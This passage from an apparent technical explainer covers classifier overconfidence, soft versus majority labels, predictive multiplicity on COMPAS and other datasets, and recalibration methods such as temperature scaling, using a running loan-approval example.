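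Soudry and colleagues conclude that a rising validation loss is a poor reason to stop training, since the predicted labels may still be improving. That advice is reasonable for someone who uses only the labels, but the model gets worse for someone who uses its confidence the longer training continues.

A model with enough features can separate almost any training sample, even when the real classes overlap. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. The labels in their model are noisy, so no boundary separates the population, but with at least as many effective features as examples, some boundary separates the training set by fitting its noise. They prove that if gradient descent then runs to convergence, the classifier's calibration error stays above a positive constant and its expected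 loss on new cases grows without limit. If training stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows.

The right stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the guarantee applies only to ideally tuned stopping. Wu and colleagues also find that, for a class of such problems, any model that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. This weakens the case for continuing to train, at least when the labels are noisy.

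Another way to limit the weights is to add a penalty proportional to ‖w‖² to the loss. This is called L2 regularisation, or weight decay in neural networks. Wu and colleagues show that early stopping has a similar effect. At matching settings, the ratio of the two solutions' norms is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between the solutions is at most 45 degrees.

The effect also appears in deep networks. Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and measured boundary thickness along lines from training images to versions altered to change the predicted class. Networks trained without weight decay had the thinnest boundaries, those trained with it had thicker ones, and those trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, had the thickest. The networks with thicker boundaries were also more accurate on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted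 images. But the training methods differ in more than the thickness they produce, so the comparison doesn't prove that thickness caused the improvement.

### Overconfidence with a correct model and plenty of data

Weights can come out too large even when the training data aren't separable. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove this for logistic regression under conditions that ought to favour it. The features are independent and normally distributed, and the labels really do follow a logistic model. The number of examples n is much larger than the number of features d, and training uses no regularisation. As n and d grow in a fixed, small ratio, the model becomes overconfident at every probability p between 0.5 and 1:

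p − (actual frequency among cases given p) ≈ C_p × d/n, with C_p > 0

A classifier gives confident predictions near its boundary because estimation error makes its weight vector longer than the true one and tilts it. Every fitted weight is slightly wrong, and with many features most of the combined error is at right angles to the true weight vector.

With 2,000 examples, 100 features and a true weight vector of length 1, the approximations in the proof give a fitted vector with a component of about 1.05 along the true direction and 0.49 perpendicular to it. The fitted vector's length is about 1.16, and it points about 25 degrees away from the true one. A case with a confidence of 0.9 has a fitted logit of 2.2, but the true logits of such cases average only about 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85. The true logits also vary around that average. Because the sigmoid flattens towards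 the top, those below the average lower the mean probability more than those above raise it, so the classifier is right in about 84% of these cases.

The proof generalises this calculation. Bai and colleagues write the calibration gap in terms of the fitted vector's length and angle. They use earlier results to show that both converge to fixed values as n and d grow, then expand those values for small d/n to show that the gap is positive. Their simulations used 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, including the case of 2,000. Logistic regression was overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5, and the measured curves nearly matched the predicted ones.

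Overconfidence also appeared with real images, whose pixels are not independent normal variables. A logistic regression on 25,000 images from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 pixel values per image, was overconfident on the true labels. It was more overconfident on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having the wrong form for the data.

The size of this effect depends on d/n, the ratio of features to training examples. In the classical analysis, where d stays fixed while n grows, the error is about equally likely to go in either direction. For a lender with two features and 10,000 loans, the ratio is 0.0002 and the effect is negligible. A lender with 200 features and 4,000 loans has the same ratio as the simulation with 2,000 examples and should expect a noticeable gap.

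Bai and colleagues note that L2 regularisation generally reduces the gap in their model, provided it shortens the fitted vector without turning it too far from the true direction. The penalty that gives the best calibration may not give the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy can still end up with an overconfident model.

Overconfidence isn't inevitable, though. The result depends on the sigmoid's shape, which is concave for positive logits, meaning that it rises ever more slowly. Bai and colleagues construct a problem in which both the data and the model use a different curve, very close to

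1/2 + (z − sin z) / 4π for z between −2π and 2π

This curve is nearly flat at zero and then steepens. The fitted model is underconfident only for probabilities between 0.5 and about 0.51. Any curve that levels off at 1 must be concave somewhere above zero, so no model that uses one can be underconfident at every confidence level.

### How majority labels hide disagreement

The results so far take the training labels as given. But for many tasks, developers ask several people to label each example and keep only the majority's choice as a hard label, which names one class. A soft label instead records the share of people who chose each class.

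Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 over whether certain jokes are harassment. With soft labels, which record that split, the loss on each joke is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of harassment. This loss is lowest at p = 0.6 and nearly triples if p rises to 0.99. With majority labels, each joke counts as harassment, and the loss is −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. Majority labels remove the overlap between classes that would have kept the weights small.

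A single label per joke doesn't have to cause this problem. If each label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, about 40 percent of similar jokes are labelled "not harassment", and the best predicted probability of harassment for the group is again about 0.6. But a model flexible enough to memorise each joke's label can still separate the jokes by label, and then its weights grow as before.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured how much people disagree about each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. They recruited 2,571 people online, each of whom sorted 200 images into the ten classes. After excluding 14 people who failed attention checks, they had 511,400 judgments, about 51 for each of the 10,000 images. The dataset is known as CIFAR-10H. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to tell apart.

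The researchers then trained eight network designs on these images, once with the usual hard labels and once with the human distributions as soft labels. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent and lowered the loss from 0.7 to 0.5. On less familiar images, such as gazelles labelled as deer, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent and the loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong but only slightly less confident when right, a pattern that a uniform drop in confidence would not produce.

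Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three datasets in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. The first is a set of 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover different levels of disagreement. The second, ChaosNLI, has 100 judgments per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The third, POPQUORN, has about seven politeness ratings per text. They kept a pretrained model fixed and trained a small network on its outputs. They scored the predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when a predicted distribution exactly matches the annotators'.

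| Dataset | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H subset | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The paper reports an average reduction in divergence of 32 percent, but in its results that figure is for the photographs alone. The average over the three datasets is about 20 percent. Soft labels also made the models' uncertainty follow human disagreement more closely, but on ChaosNLI the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.28, so uncertainty still didn't predict very well which items people would dispute.

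Majority labels also distort evaluation. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset with three clusters. In the middle cluster, annotators split 70 to 30, so the majority label was always the same. They trained a small network on majority labels, then used more majority labels to rescale its logits, which made them about 1.6 times as large. Measured against majority labels, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percentage points. Measured against labels drawn from individual annotators, it rose from 6.26 to 9.64 points. A developer who checked only the majority labels would have concluded that rescaling had helped.

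The same paper also tested what kind of label the adjustment needs. For one network on CIFAR-10H, setting the scale with majority labels left a gap of 4.29 points against individual judgments. Using all the human judgments for each image reduced the gap to 1.51 points, and using one randomly chosen judgment per image reduced it to 1.45. This supports the distinction between a majority label and a single person's label, at least when training adjusts only one number and can't memorise anything.

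Collecting many labels per example is expensive, and two papers from 2026 examine how much of the benefit depends on it. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* criticizes earlier studies of soft labels for not systematically comparing them with label smoothing. Label smoothing moves the same share of the probability from the labelled class to the others in every example, and needs no extra annotators. Peterson and colleagues found that human labels gave a better fit to human uncertainty than some other ways of softening labels, but they did not try a range of smoothing strengths.

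*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) measures how much different corrections improve a model that rates the severity of cyberbullying, using five labels per comment. It reports the Brier score, which is lower when predictions are closer to the annotators' distribution. The model trained on majority labels scored 0.294. Dividing all its logits by one constant, chosen without any label distributions, lowered the score to 0.182. Using the distributions for further calibration and for training lowered it to 0.137. About 70 percent of the total improvement therefore came from making the model less confident overall, which widens the range of cases it is unsure about. The rest required information about which comments people disagree on, or at least a more flexible correction than a single constant.

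### The right confidence for a 60–40 split

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators split 60 to 40 on a case, a model should report 60 percent confidence in the majority label, and that claiming certainty would be false. This is correct if confidence means the chance that another annotator from the same pool would choose that label. An estimate of that chance from 100 annotators has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

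Confidence could also mean the chance that most of the pool would choose the label. If every possible split was equally likely beforehand, 60 votes out of 100 make that chance about 98 percent. A model trained on majority labels estimates something close to this chance, so its high confidence isn't necessarily an error. But a moderator who sees "98 percent harassment" will probably assume that hardly anyone would disagree. When only five annotators vote and they split three to two, the chance that most of the pool would side with the three is just 66 percent, yet the majority label is the same as if all five had agreed.

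When something other than opinion settles the label, the right confidence is the share of similar cases that turn out to have that label, rather than either number. If 60 of 100 dermatologists call a skin lesion malignant, biopsies might show that well over or well under 60% of such lesions are malignant. For the borderline loan applicant, the right confidence is the share of similar borrowers who repay, whatever loan officers would have guessed. The votes are still evidence about the answer, but their value depends on how accurate the voters have been.

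There may be no fact about whether a joke is harassment beyond how people judge it, but the split in their judgments still depends on who is asked. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that annotators' demographics influenced their politeness ratings. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another consider the joke harassment. In a pool drawn equally from both groups, 60 percent would call it harassment, but in a pool with three times as many people from the second group, only 50 percent would. So the right confidence is undefined until someone decides whose judgments the model should predict.

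## Would another equally good model decide the case the same way?

The lender's model came from one set of past loans, and another set from the same population would have produced slightly different weights. With 2,000 loans and two uncorrelated features, chance would typically shift each weight by about 0.05. Model A below is the original, and models B and C are what two other samples might have produced.

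| Applicant | A: income − 0.5 × debt | B: 1.05 × income − 0.45 × debt | C: 0.95 × income − 0.55 × debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Borderline (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Novel (8, 2) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| High income, very high debt (4, 8) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

If both features are normally distributed, B and C disagree about only 4 percent of applicants. Nearly all of these people are so close to the boundary that either label is right about half the time, so switching models hardly changes the accuracy. The switch still matters to the borderline applicant, whom B labels a repayer and C a defaulter. With a threshold of 0.8, the lender refuses this applicant whichever of the three models it uses, but the choice of model now affects other people. Someone at (1.4, 0) gets 0.81 from B and 0.79 from C, and so would get the loan only if the lender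 used B.

### Counting the people whose label depends on the model

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models of nearly equal accuracy give the same case different labels. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it by comparing the most accurate model, h₀, with every competing model whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people to whom at least one competing model gives a different label from h₀. Discrepancy is the largest share whose labels would change if the developer replaced h₀ with a single competing model:

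ambiguity = (1/n) Σ_i max_h 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)]

discrepancy = max_h (1/n) Σ_i 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)]

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity allows a different competing model for each person, while discrepancy requires the same one for everyone.

Their smallest example has 100 people, 25 at each corner of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. A straight boundary can get at most three corners right, and four boundaries do this, each getting a different corner wrong. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50 percent. No corner gets the same label from all four, so the ambiguity is 100 percent.

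Accuracy limits discrepancy. With two classes, two models disagree about a case only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy can't exceed the sum of their error rates. That sum is at most ε plus twice the error rate of h₀. In the square, h₀ misclassifies 25 percent of people, and the discrepancy reaches this limit.

US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published a dataset of people scored by COMPAS, and the best linear classifier on 5,380 of these records was wrong about rearrest 32.7 percent of the time. For each person, Marx and colleagues computed the most accurate linear classifier that would give that person the opposite label, then checked whether its error was within one percentage point of the best. It was for 44 percent of people, a share they call ambiguity. Replacing the best classifier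 with a single other one within that margin could change up to 17 percent of the predictions, which they call discrepancy. Across eight recidivism datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent. On a version of COMPAS that predicts violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9 percent for African-Americans and 37.2 percent for white people.

These are worst-case figures, because a person counts as ambiguous if even one specially constructed model changes their label. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the weights, ambiguity on COMPAS was 10 percent and discrepancy 7 percent. They warn that such a search can reveal multiplicity but can't rule it out.

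Two equally good models can also disagree about a person's risk and still assign the same label, because both estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore counts the people whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount between such models. It also notes that ambiguity equals the abstention rate of a developer who abstains on every conflicting case. On COMPAS, that developer would send 44 percent of cases to someone else.

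### Equal on familiar cases, different on unfamiliar ones

Models can also agree closely on the training distribution but diverge outside it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because ordinary testing can't show which one the developer has.

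The simplest case D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. By the standard formula, 30 percent of the population would be infected at the same time at the peak in the first case, and under 5 percent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the initial guess for D, an arbitrary setting of the fitting procedure.

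The same thing happened with real genetic data. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that a model can use any one of a cluster in place of the others. The researchers built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure that used different variants from each cluster, and trained them on data from mostly British participants. The models all performed similarly on other British participants but varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so picking the model that did best on British participants would have helped little in finding one that did well on non-British participants.

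Because of underspecification, the loan model can give the novel applicant 0.999 while the earlier version with an extra hidden unit gives 0.22. Models A, B and C agree about this applicant only because all three are straight-line rules.

### Self-consistency on the COMPAS data

Ambiguity is about whether any good model would change a person's label. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, ask how often ordinary retraining would change it. They simulate new training sets by bootstrapping, which means drawing examples at random from the existing set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the old one. They train one model on each new set and compare the models' labels for the same test case.

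Self-consistency is the probability that two of these models agree. If a of the B models vote for one class and b for the other, there are B(B − 1) ordered pairs of different models, and 2ab of those pairs disagree. The estimate is therefore

self-consistency = 1 − 2ab / (B(B − 1))

When 100 models split 50 to 50 on a case, the chance that two of them picked at random agree is 1 − 5,000/9,900, or 0.495. A 90 to 10 split gives 0.82, and a unanimous vote gives 1. The minimum is about 0.5 because, in an even split, two models agree about as often as two coin tosses match.

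With 101 random forests trained on COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the forests predicted a different label from the majority. Nearly a quarter of the cases had a self-consistency close to 0.5, so their predicted label depended almost entirely on which records happened to be in the training sample.

The share of COMPAS cases below 0.75 depended heavily on the algorithm. It was about 23 percent for logistic regression, 54 percent for random forests and 63 percent for single decision trees. Logistic regression was also the most accurate of the three, so a developer could have avoided much of this arbitrariness without losing accuracy.

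A study of Catalan prisons found much less disagreement. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of 17,542 releases to build alternatives to RisCanvi, the risk tool those prisons have used since 2009. Their 78 scoring models were similarly accurate but weighted the features quite differently. Two models picked at random agreed about a case 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of cases. The models disagreed mostly on cases near the boundary.

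The models agreed far more than they had to because they mostly made the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo prove a lower bound on agreement, which is 57 percent for 78 models that are each wrong on 30 percent of cases. The 91 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the COMPAS results, though. These models came from different starting points of a search over the same training data, so the figure doesn't include the effect of drawing a new sample. The researchers also required every model to raise the score for adverse factors and to have similar error rates across groups, which ruled out many competitors.

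### An ensemble that abstains when its members disagree

An ensemble is a set of models that decide together, usually by majority vote. A majority vote always produces a label, even when the models split 51 to 50. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain when self-consistency falls below a minimum, which they set at 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree for the ensemble to give a label.

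They tested a simple ensemble, in which each voter is one model, and a super ensemble, in which each voter is a majority vote of many models. These inner votes average out some of the variation before the final count. The table shows their results with random forests, as percentages for the two groups named in each row.

| Dataset | Error of single forests | Simple: abstains | Simple: error on the rest | Super: abstains | Super: error on the rest |
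|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (non-white / white) | 36.9 / 35.9 | 53.9 / 53.6 | 23.3 / 23.9 | 10.6 / 10.8 | 32.3 / 30.2 |
| Census income (women / men) | 9.0 / 21.2 | 11.2 / 28.4 | 4.2 / 10.7 | 2.0 / 5.4 | 6.6 / 17.3 |
| Taiwan credit (women / men) | 20.5 / 23.3 | 24.0 / 28.1 | 12.0 / 13.9 | 3.9 / 4.7 | 15.8 / 18.3 |
| New York mortgages (Hispanic / non-Hispanic) | 19.1 / 18.0 | 33.9 / 30.3 | 5.8 / 6.3 | 9.5 / 8.1 | 13.7 / 12.7 |

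The simple ensemble is more accurate on the cases it decides, but it abstains on many more. The cases it abstains on are hard. On the census data, the error rate among those cases was close to 40 percent, compared with 17 percent for single forests on all cases.

Some of the improvement from abstaining comes from leaving only easy cases. On a German credit dataset, a simple ensemble of decision trees abstained on 65 percent of applicants, and its error fell from about 32 percent to 10 percent on the rest. It gave at least 97 percent of those applicants the same label. A lender using it would get accurate labels for the applicants who were easiest to approve, but almost no help in finding the bad risks.

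### What this implies for measured differences between groups

Fairness researchers often train a few models on a dataset like COMPAS, find that error rates differ between groups, and test a method for closing the gap. Cooper and colleagues object that the gap can vary widely from one retrained model to the next, so a few models are too few to establish that it exists. When they averaged over many models or used their ensembles, they found small gaps on most benchmarks without applying any fairness method. They conclude that most of these benchmarks are close to fair once one accounts for arbitrariness.

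The point about unreliable measurement is well supported, but the COMPAS figures don't support the conclusion about fairness. The paper defines the false positive rate in the usual way, as the share of people not rearrested whom the model labelled as future offenders. But in its tables, the false positive and false negative figures for each group add up to the group's total error, so they are shares of everyone in the group. This makes the groups look more alike, because rearrest was more common among non-white defendants (49 percent, against 39 percent for white defendants).

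Applying the usual definition to the same tables gives a false positive rate of 35 percent for non-white defendants and 26 percent for white ones with single forests. The gap is 9 points, where the table reports 2. With the simple ensemble, the rates fall to 20 and 10 percent, so both groups gain but the gap remains. The difference in how often the two groups receive the "will reoffend" label grows from 13 to 24 points. Removing arbitrary decisions therefore didn't remove the group difference on COMPAS. (How abstention itself affects different groups is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

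### Models can agree and all be wrong

Self-consistency doesn't depend on the correct label, so it can't measure accuracy. On COMPAS, at least 87 of the 101 forests agreed on each case that the simple ensemble decided, but the ensemble was wrong on 23 to 24 percent of those cases. A person whose circumstances changed after release may have the same features as people who reoffended, and every model trained on those features will make the same mistake.

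Self-consistency is less reliable on novel inputs, because models may share an assumption that makes them agree even without data. Resampling the lender's records can't create an applicant with an income of 8. If the lender trained 101 straight-line models on bootstrapped samples, all of them would predict that the novel applicant will repay, giving a self-consistency of 1. The borderline applicant, about whom the lender has plenty of evidence, would score near 0.5. More flexible models might, but won't always, disagree about the novel applicant, which is why some developers use ensembles to detect unfamiliar inputs.

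Using models from different developers doesn't fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. The paper warns that in hiring, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects may be rejected by others too. An employer who got the same answer from three models would have less evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

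### Does arbitrariness wrong anyone if accuracy is unchanged?

If the lender chooses model C over model B, the borderline applicant doesn't get a loan, but somebody else on the other side of the boundary benefits, and the lender makes about as many mistakes either way. People disagree about whether the applicant has a legitimate complaint.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision is usually not a moral wrong in itself. It becomes one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data, and so shut a person out of a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. An applicant rejected by one lender can try another, so on this view the serious problem arises when every lender uses model C. Correlated errors make such exclusion more likely even when institutions buy different products.

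Cooper and colleagues take the stricter view that arbitrary classification is a form of unfairness, one that fairness research has mostly overlooked, and a threat to the legitimacy of automated decisions. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects it to legal rules against arbitrary treatment and to due process. The objection is that even if the model is accurate on average, the decision-maker has no reason to give this particular person this outcome. Marx and colleagues conclude that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

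Any threshold separates people who are nearly identical, which is a difficulty for the stricter view. Someone at 0.79 and someone at 0.81 will get different answers from any lender with a cutoff of 0.8, even one that knows the true probabilities. With multiplicity, the order of the two people can also depend on the training sample, so the lender can't even claim that it approved the better risk. The same complaint can apply to a single model that never changes. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) counts a language model's decision as arbitrary when it changes with the order of the answer options or with a rewording that keeps the meaning.

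Arbitrary scores matter less if the people who make the final decision aren't swayed by them. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models, trained on slightly different historical data, put over 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. Seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially. But these officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used no score as a cutoff. When a lender approves loans automatically, nobody weighs the score against other evidence.

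Another response, proposed by Singh and Castillo, is to assign each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the competing models produces. They argue that when a decision is punitive, the institution should bear the burden of its own uncertainty. On releases from 2019, this policy cut the false positive rate to 28 percent, from 43 percent for their standard scoring models. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 percent, and the public bears the harm from those errors.

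For the lender, the equivalent policy is to approve anyone whom at least one competing model would approve. Near the threshold, this costs little. If the applicant at (1.4, 0) really has a 0.79 chance of repaying, the expected return is 0.79 − 4 × 0.21 = −0.05, a loss of about 5 percent of what a repaid loan earns. Far from the data, the most favourable model may have no evidence for its prediction, and the same policy would approve the novel applicant because of the 0.999 estimate.

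## Can recalibration correct the confidence?

A lender can correct its model's probabilities without retraining the model. Recalibration compares the model's confidence with actual outcomes on a calibration set, a sample of labelled cases not used in training, and adjusts future probabilities to match. It can undo much of the overconfidence that oversized weights cause near the boundary, but it does much less to correct the model's confidence about the applicant at (8, 2).

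### Measuring the error

Suppose the lender's model labelled 200 applicants in the calibration set as repayers. It gave 100 of them a 0.9 probability of repaying, and 80 of those repaid. It gave the other 100 a probability of 0.6, and 60 repaid. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct labels on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. The second group's point, (0.6, 0.6), is on the diagonal, but the first group's point, (0.9, 0.8), is below it because the model is overconfident for that group.

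Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. Real confidences take many different values, so researchers first sort the cases into bins of similar confidence. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. For the 200 applicants, the ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

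The measured gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the width of the bins. In a wide bin, cases that are 10 points overconfident can cancel out cases that are 10 points underconfident. Narrower bins hold fewer cases, so chance alone produces a larger gap. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten cases a confidence of 0.9, the measured gap will average about 0.07. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration in a family of image models.

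A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. Of the 200 applicants, 140 repaid, so a model that gave everyone a 0.7 probability of repaying would have an ECE of zero without telling any of them apart. The Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, also depends on how well a model separates applicants who repay from those who don't. Lower is better, and the overconfident model scores 0.205 against the constant model's 0.210 because it ranks the better risks higher. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures for this reason and treats ECE as secondary.

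### Three ways to correct the probabilities

Platt scaling fits a small logistic regression whose only feature is the model's logit z:

corrected probability = σ(az + b)

The lender runs the model on the calibration set, records the logits, and finds the a and b that minimize cross-entropy loss on the known outcomes. For the 200 applicants, a is about 0.55 and b is about 0.18.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve, only that a higher original probability never gets a lower corrected one. The lender sorts the cases by probability and computes the repayment rate at each level. Suppose the rates at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are 55, 75, 65 and 85 percent, with equally many cases at each level. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both their pooled rate of 70 percent. It repeats this until no rate is lower than the one before it, so the corrected probabilities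 rise in steps.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The lender again picks the value with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the calibration set. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search finds the best value. At that value, the average loss on the calibration set equals the average loss expected if the corrected probabilities were right. For the 200 applicants, the best T is about 1.54.

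| | Group of which 80% repaid | Group of which 60% repaid | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Platt scaling | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

A single temperature can't lower the 0.9 without also lowering the 0.6, which was already right. The other two methods fit both groups exactly because they can adjust two numbers, but they also fit the chance variation in this sample, so some error would return with new applicants.

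Temperature scaling exactly corrects the confidence when all the weights are too large by the same factor. In the earlier example where the loan model's weights had tripled, a temperature of 3 restores every original probability. Temperature scaling can't fix weights that point in the wrong direction, because it doesn't move the decision boundary.

### Why a single number became the standard

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this was no longer true. Most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4 and 10 percent. They also compared several corrections, including matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling to many classes by replacing the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix of adjustable numbers.

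| Network and data | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 9.2% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Word-averaging network, Reuters news | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit, and the CIFAR-100 calibration set had only 5,000 images. Matrix scaling overfitted so badly that calibration was worse than with no correction. Temperature scaling did best on the image tasks, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second.

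Temperature scaling also never changes the predicted label, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling has this property. They show that if the largest entry of Wz + b is in the same position as the largest entry of the logits z for every z, then W must be a positive multiple of the identity matrix plus a matrix whose rows are all identical, and b must be the same for every class. The identical rows and the constant b add the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. The rescaling is therefore equivalent to multiplying the logits by a positive number, which is temperature scaling.

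Platt scaling breaks this rule in the loan example. Its b of 0.18 moves the boundary, so the borderline applicant's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the prediction for an applicant with a logit of −0.2 changes from default to repayment. That could help if the original boundary was in the wrong place. A correction that preserves labels but is more flexible than a temperature has to be nonlinear, such as a small network that computes a different temperature for each input.

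Mattei and Loureiro also identify a case in which temperature scaling backfires. If the model labels every case in the calibration set correctly, lowering T always reduces the loss, so the best temperature is zero and every confidence goes to 1 (apart from exact ties). This would be right if the model were infallible, but a perfect score is more likely to result from a small calibration set. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of labelling 20 cases without an error. Developers can prevent the problem by not allowing temperatures below 1, but then they can't correct an underconfident model.

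### The novel applicant after recalibration

The calibration set comes from the same past loans as the training data, so it contains nobody like the novel applicant, and such applicants have no effect on the best temperature. If the loan model is already calibrated on familiar applicants, T is 1 and nothing changes. The table shows what higher temperatures would do, including for an applicant at (3, −3), who has the highest possible logit within the range of the training data.

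| Applicant | Logit | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Best familiar (3, −3) | 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Novel (8, 2) | 7 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

At a temperature of 2, the classifier's confidence for the novel applicant is still far above the lender's threshold of 0.8. To turn this person down, the lender would need a temperature above 5.05, which would also make it turn down every familiar applicant.

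No temperature can avoid this. With two classes, the corrected probability of repayment is σ(z/T), which always increases with z, so the applicant with the larger logit keeps the higher probability. The same holds for Platt scaling with a positive a. Isotonic regression can produce ties but can't reverse the order. It would give the novel applicant the repayment rate of the most promising familiar applicants, because its top step also covers all larger logits.

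With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 1, an input with logits 3, 2 and −10 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits 3, 1 and 1 has 0.79. At a temperature of 2, the confidences are 0.62 and 0.58. But this reordering depends only on the logits, which don't separately measure how far an input is from the training data.

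### Calibrated scores can still mix right and wrong answers

People often use confidence to decide which labels to accept, and for that purpose the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) argues that standard calibration makes it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones in vision-language models, which match images to written descriptions. The paper studies one such model, CLIP.

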